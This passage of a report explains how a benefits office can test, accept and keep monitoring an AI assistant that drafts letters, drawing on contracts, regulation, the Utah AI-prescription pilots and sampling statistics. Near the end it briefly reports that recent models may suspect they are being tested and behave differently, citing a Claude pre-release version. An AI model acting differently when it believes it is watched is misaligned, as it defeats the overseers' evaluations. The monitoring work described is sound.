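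The rule should therefore also state the review conditions, such as how many drafts caseworkers check per day and which documents they have to open. If caseworkers checked 40 drafts a day during the test, the result is weak evidence about an office where they check 120.

### What the contract and the law require

A limit has little effect if nothing happens when a system misses it. In Ontario, vendors had to supply security documents or say when they could provide them. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors sent no outside audit reports or security certificates, and five sent no threat and privacy assessments. They all declared that they kept the necessary documents, and Supply Ontario approved the vendors.

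The benefits office can make payment depend on passing the test in its contract. A vendor that fails could get thirty days to fix the assistant and one retest on new letters. After a second failure, the office could end the contract without paying a penalty. The contract should include the marking criteria and name someone to settle disputes, since a vendor with money at stake will contest borderline errors. It should also identify the exact version being tested. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's standard uses the term "formal testing" only for tests of a fixed version whose results decide whether the system goes into use.

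Public rules mostly require organisations to test and supervise AI without specifying how many errors are acceptable. Ontario's directive on AI requires ministries to assess risks and test systems on representative data. The auditor found that the tests of the facial recognition service did not meet these requirements.

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario reports that NHS guidance from April 2025 tells health organisations in England to use only AI scribes that the vendor has registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices. Vendors must also meet clinical requirements meant to establish accuracy. Class I is the lowest-risk category, and manufacturers generally assess such devices themselves, so registration does not replace a hospital's own test. In Canada, a participant at the C.D. Howe Institute meeting noted, scribes generally fall outside the rules for medical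 devices.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. Developers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. Deployers must follow those instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. A tool that only drafts replies may fall outside the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions, so the office would need legal advice. It would also need to check when these duties take effect, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

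In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum telling US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to prepare for the results they expect in real conditions. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, but states and counties run many benefits offices. Neither it nor the EU Act sets a maximum error rate for letters about benefits, so an office that follows them still has to choose its own limits and be ready to explain them to a claimant who received a wrong answer.

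## Whether the result still holds after acceptance

Suppose the assistant passes the office's second test, and the office starts using it for routine letters while caseworkers still write the complex ones. The test measured one version of the assistant on a few months' mail, under the rules in force at the time, with caseworkers who checked drafts at a certain pace. If any of these changes, the error rate may change too.

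### What can change

If caseworkers catch a share $d$ of the errors in drafts, the share of letters that go out wrong is

$$(1-d)\sum_h W_h\,e_h,$$

where $W_h$ is the share of the mail in group $h$ and $e_h$ is the assistant's error rate on that group. A new version of the assistant alters the error rates, a change in the mail alters the weights, and less careful checking lowers $d$.

The vendor may replace the model, rewrite its instructions or change how the assistant searches the regulations. Even an update that improves average accuracy can introduce errors on letters that the old version got right. The office can find these errors by running the same letters through the assistant before and after the update and comparing the results.

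The Digital Transformation Agency warns that a system that learns during use can behave differently without a new version number, and says the supplier should confirm whether its system does this. The office should therefore rerun some letters regularly, even if the supplier reports no changes.

The office can also cause the problem. A clerk might add a leaflet about part-time work to the library that the assistant searches, and the assistant might then quote the leaflet's rounded figures instead of the regulation's. The same before-and-after comparison would show the effect, provided somebody logs the change and reruns the letters.

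The assistant's error rate can rise because the mail changes, even if the assistant does not. Suppose 2% of routine letters leave out an essential fact, and the assistant gets 25% of those wrong and 0.5% of the others, for an overall error rate of about 1%. If the office redesigns its web form and drops the question about working hours, the share of incomplete letters might rise to 10%, which would raise the error rate to about 3%. The office can detect this change by checking a random sample of current mail or counting the incomplete letters. Rerunning old letters would not reveal it, because they came in on the old form.

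Changes in the law are easy to foresee, but a test can miss their effects if its answer key is out of date. If parliament raises the earnings limit on 1 April, an assistant that keeps quoting the old limit will write the same drafts as in March, and they will now be wrong. The old answer key will pass those drafts and fail correct ones, so somebody has to revise it before the new rule starts. Testers can then take the letters whose correct answers change, move their dates past 1 April, and check whether the assistant applies the new limit.

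Finally, caseworkers may check less as they get used to the assistant. If 1% of drafts are wrong and the share of errors they catch falls from 60% to 20%, the share of letters sent with errors doubles from 0.4% to 0.8%. Caseworkers would also complain less, spend less time on each draft and make fewer corrections, but the same would happen if the drafts improved.

The office can distinguish the two explanations by planting errors. Suppose it adds 20 flawed drafts to the queue each month, stops any that caseworkers miss from going out, and investigates if they catch seven or fewer. It would investigate in about 2% of months if caseworkers had a 60% chance of catching each flawed draft, and in about 97% of months if they had a 20% chance.

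### Staged acceptance in Utah

A buyer can limit the harm from a mistaken acceptance by handing over the work in stages. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults upload photos of their faces and answer health questions, and the system chooses from preapproved topical treatments. The state relaxed its licensing rules for the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that this is not an endorsement.

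The pilot has three stages of physician review, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews prescriptions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, however, the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the second stage covers about 500 more patients, which would bring the total for the first two stages to about 600.

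If the physicians found no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate would be

$$1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 3\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.05^{1/500}\approx 0.6\%$$

after 100 and 500 patients. The first stage therefore limits the risk in the second. Even at an error rate of 3%, the next 400 patients would receive about 12 wrong prescriptions. The reviews in that stage are daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), so a physician could correct each mistake quickly.

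The calculation counts each patient as one independent case, however many refills the patient gets. It also assumes that the system stays the same and that later patients resemble the early ones. Fadul hopes the service will one day treat patients as young as 13, but results from adults would not cover adolescents.

The largest assumption is that the reviewers notice every error. In the earlier study of AI-drafted messages, physicians caught at best about a third of the planted errors. If the reviewers here caught only a third, the bounds would triple to about 9% and 1.8%. A physician who sees the system's recommendation first may also accept a treatment she would not have chosen herself, so some reviewers could choose a treatment from the photographs before seeing the system's choice. The reviewers should also be independent of the company, whereas Fadul is on the physician team overseeing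 the pilot. The agreement does allow Nolla to share data with outside auditors vetted by the state.

An error-free first stage may be unlikely in any case. Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If physicians disagreed with 4%, the chance of no disagreements in 100 patients would be under 2%. Four disagreements would be typical, and if all four were errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 9%. Some would probably not be errors, since two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams. Someone therefore has to decide which disagreements count as errors.

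An earlier Utah pilot gives a reason not to rely on pre-launch figures. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that, in the company's data from before the pilot, the system matched doctors in more than 99% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of use, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the two agreement figures may not count the same thing. Still, the first suggested about one disagreement per 100 recommended renewals, and there were nine. The state has begun an independent review.

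One good feature of Doctronic's stages is that each class of drug is reviewed separately. Physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class, then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If all 250 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for that class would be 1.2%. A check of 250 renewals across all classes could include hardly any for a rare one. The 10% sample is harder to defend, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many cases reviewers check, and 10% of a class with 50 renewals a week is only five.

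Each stage also needs a pass mark, so that a system stays under close review until its results are good enough, rather than moving on once enough patients have signed up. In a third Utah pilot, the company Legion renews psychiatric medication. The Utah Department of Commerce lets the system move to monthly random sampling only after physicians have agreed with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Legion could pass with at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second, which would give upper bounds on the disagreement rate of about 3.6% and 1.6%.

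Physicians have objected to the renewal pilots. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about Doctronic's pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The American College of Physicians argues that a system's agreement with reviewers does not by itself show that it is safe to use independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, complains that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

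Both criticisms are fair, but they call for different remedies. Better evidence from reviewers and from patients' outcomes would answer the first criticism. Nolla's weekly check-ins could help, since they could show that a patient's skin is getting worse without relying on a reviewer. The second criticism would rule out any system that works without approval of each case, however accurate it was. If the buyer accepts occasional review in principle, the remaining question is how quickly it would reveal a problem.

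### How long a weekly sample takes to reveal a problem

Suppose the benefits office picks 20 routine letters at random each week, and its markers judge the drafts by the same criteria as in the acceptance test. At an error rate of 1%, they will find at least one wrong draft in 18% of weeks, so a single error is no cause for alarm. The office decides to investigate when it finds two or more in one week. With an error rate of $p$, the chance of this is

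$$1-(1-p)^{20}-20p(1-p)^{19},$$

which is 1.7% when $p$ is 1% and 26.4% when $p$ is 5%. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 5%, the office will wait 3.8 weeks on average for the alarm, and ten weeks to have a 95% chance of one.

| Letters marked per week | Errors that set off the alarm | Average time between false alarms at 1% | Average wait at 5% | Wait for a 95% chance of an alarm at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
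| 20 | 1 | 5.5 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 20 | 2 | 59 weeks | 3.8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 100 | 4 | 54 weeks | 1.3 weeks | 3 weeks |

The assistant drafts about 2,100 routine letters a week, so the jump would add about 80 wrong drafts a week, or more than 300 over the average wait. An office that finds this unacceptable can mark 100 letters a week, or mark 20 and accept a false alarm every five or six weeks. Smaller changes take much longer to find. If the error rate only doubled to 2%, weekly samples of 20 would take about 17 weeks on average to trigger the two-error alarm.

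After an alarm, the office could mark another 200 recent letters and treat six or more errors as confirmation. It would find that many about 94% of the time if the error rate were 5%, and less than 2% of the time if it were 1%. While it checks, it can have caseworkers write letters of the affected kind themselves.

After about 31 weeks, the office has marked as many letters in its weekly samples as in its 628-letter acceptance test. If nothing important has changed in that time, it can calculate a new upper bound from the combined samples. As in the acceptance test, it should mark both the draft and the letter that went out.

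Some recent models often suspect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Marking a sample of the drafts that the assistant wrote in ordinary use partly addresses this problem.

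### Rerunning a fixed set and retesting

A weekly sample is too slow for checking an update, so the office also needs a fixed set of perhaps 200 letters with known right answers, which it can rerun in a day. The set should cover the main rules and include letters the assistant once got wrong. Because the letters are chosen this way, the assistant's error rate on them does not estimate its error rate on the office's mail.

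Drafts vary from run to run, so a few letters will change from right to wrong even without an update. The office can rerun the set before the update to see how many usually do, and compare the versions by the paired method described earlier. If ten letters change and nine of them go from right to wrong, an update that made no difference to accuracy would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. A new error that could stop somebody's payment is worth investigating even if it is the only one.

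The measurements can go wrong too. In *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) describe a mismatch between two parts of their own testing software that recorded every failed script as a success. Their automated tests missed the error, and they found it only by searching the database. They also had to revise the format of their results 13 times in five weeks, which made it easy to compare scores that weren't comparable. The office can protect itself by making sure every batch includes some drafts it knows are wrong, and by recording which version of the criteria the markers used.

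Some events call for a full retest on new letters, with the same acceptance rule:

- The vendor replaces the model or changes how the assistant finds regulations.
- A new benefit or a major change in the rules affects many letters.
- The extra 200 letters confirm an alarm from the weekly sample.
- The office wants to use the assistant for complex letters, or expects each caseworker to check many more drafts than in the test.

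The contract has to support retesting. Utah's agreement with Nolla allows changes to the pilot's methods and safety protocol only in writing and signed by all parties. A benefits office could require notice of every change and the right to keep the old version until the new one passes a retest. It can then put the new version through the stages again, starting with a period in which experienced staff check every draft.

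### Expiry dates and repeated validation

Events that call for a retest can go unnoticed, so there is reason to retest after a fixed time too. Gilda and Gilda propose that every evaluation score carry an expiry date, along with a statement of what it covers and how strong the evidence is. They suggest that ratings by crowd workers might be valid for weeks, a controlled study with human evaluators for months, and a formal proof indefinitely. Once a result expired, it would count as "uncertain, not disproved".

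The idea suits public benchmarks well, since models may train on the questions within months of publication. Letters that the office keeps secret avoid this problem. A result on them goes out of date when the assistant, the mail or the rules change, and these changes don't follow a schedule. A vendor can make a test result obsolete by changing the assistant a day after the office signs the contract, while an unchanged system with steady mail may perform the same for years. Gilda and Gilda leave the question of how fast results go out of date to future research, so any particular date is a judgement. The office might choose a year, or the date of the annual change in benefit rates, and retest earlier if one of the listed events occurs.

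They also respond to the objection that teams might rerun a test just to renew its date, saying that repeating weak evidence doesn't make it stronger. If a vendor reruns its twenty scripted scenarios every month, the results are recent but show no more about the office's mail than the first ones did.

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the first version of Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising false alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. A validation from 2019 would not have revealed this problem. In *Nature Medicine* in 2023, Youssef and colleagues argued that hospitals should repeatedly validate models on their own patients instead of relying on a single test at another site.

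A sepsis model is easier to revalidate in one respect, because hospital records later show which patients developed sepsis. But once doctors act on the alerts, a patient treated early may never meet the criteria for sepsis, and a useful alert then looks like a false alarm. The benefits office avoids that problem by saving each draft before a caseworker changes it, but it has to pay people to mark the drafts. At nine minutes a draft, a weekly sample of 20 takes one marker three hours.
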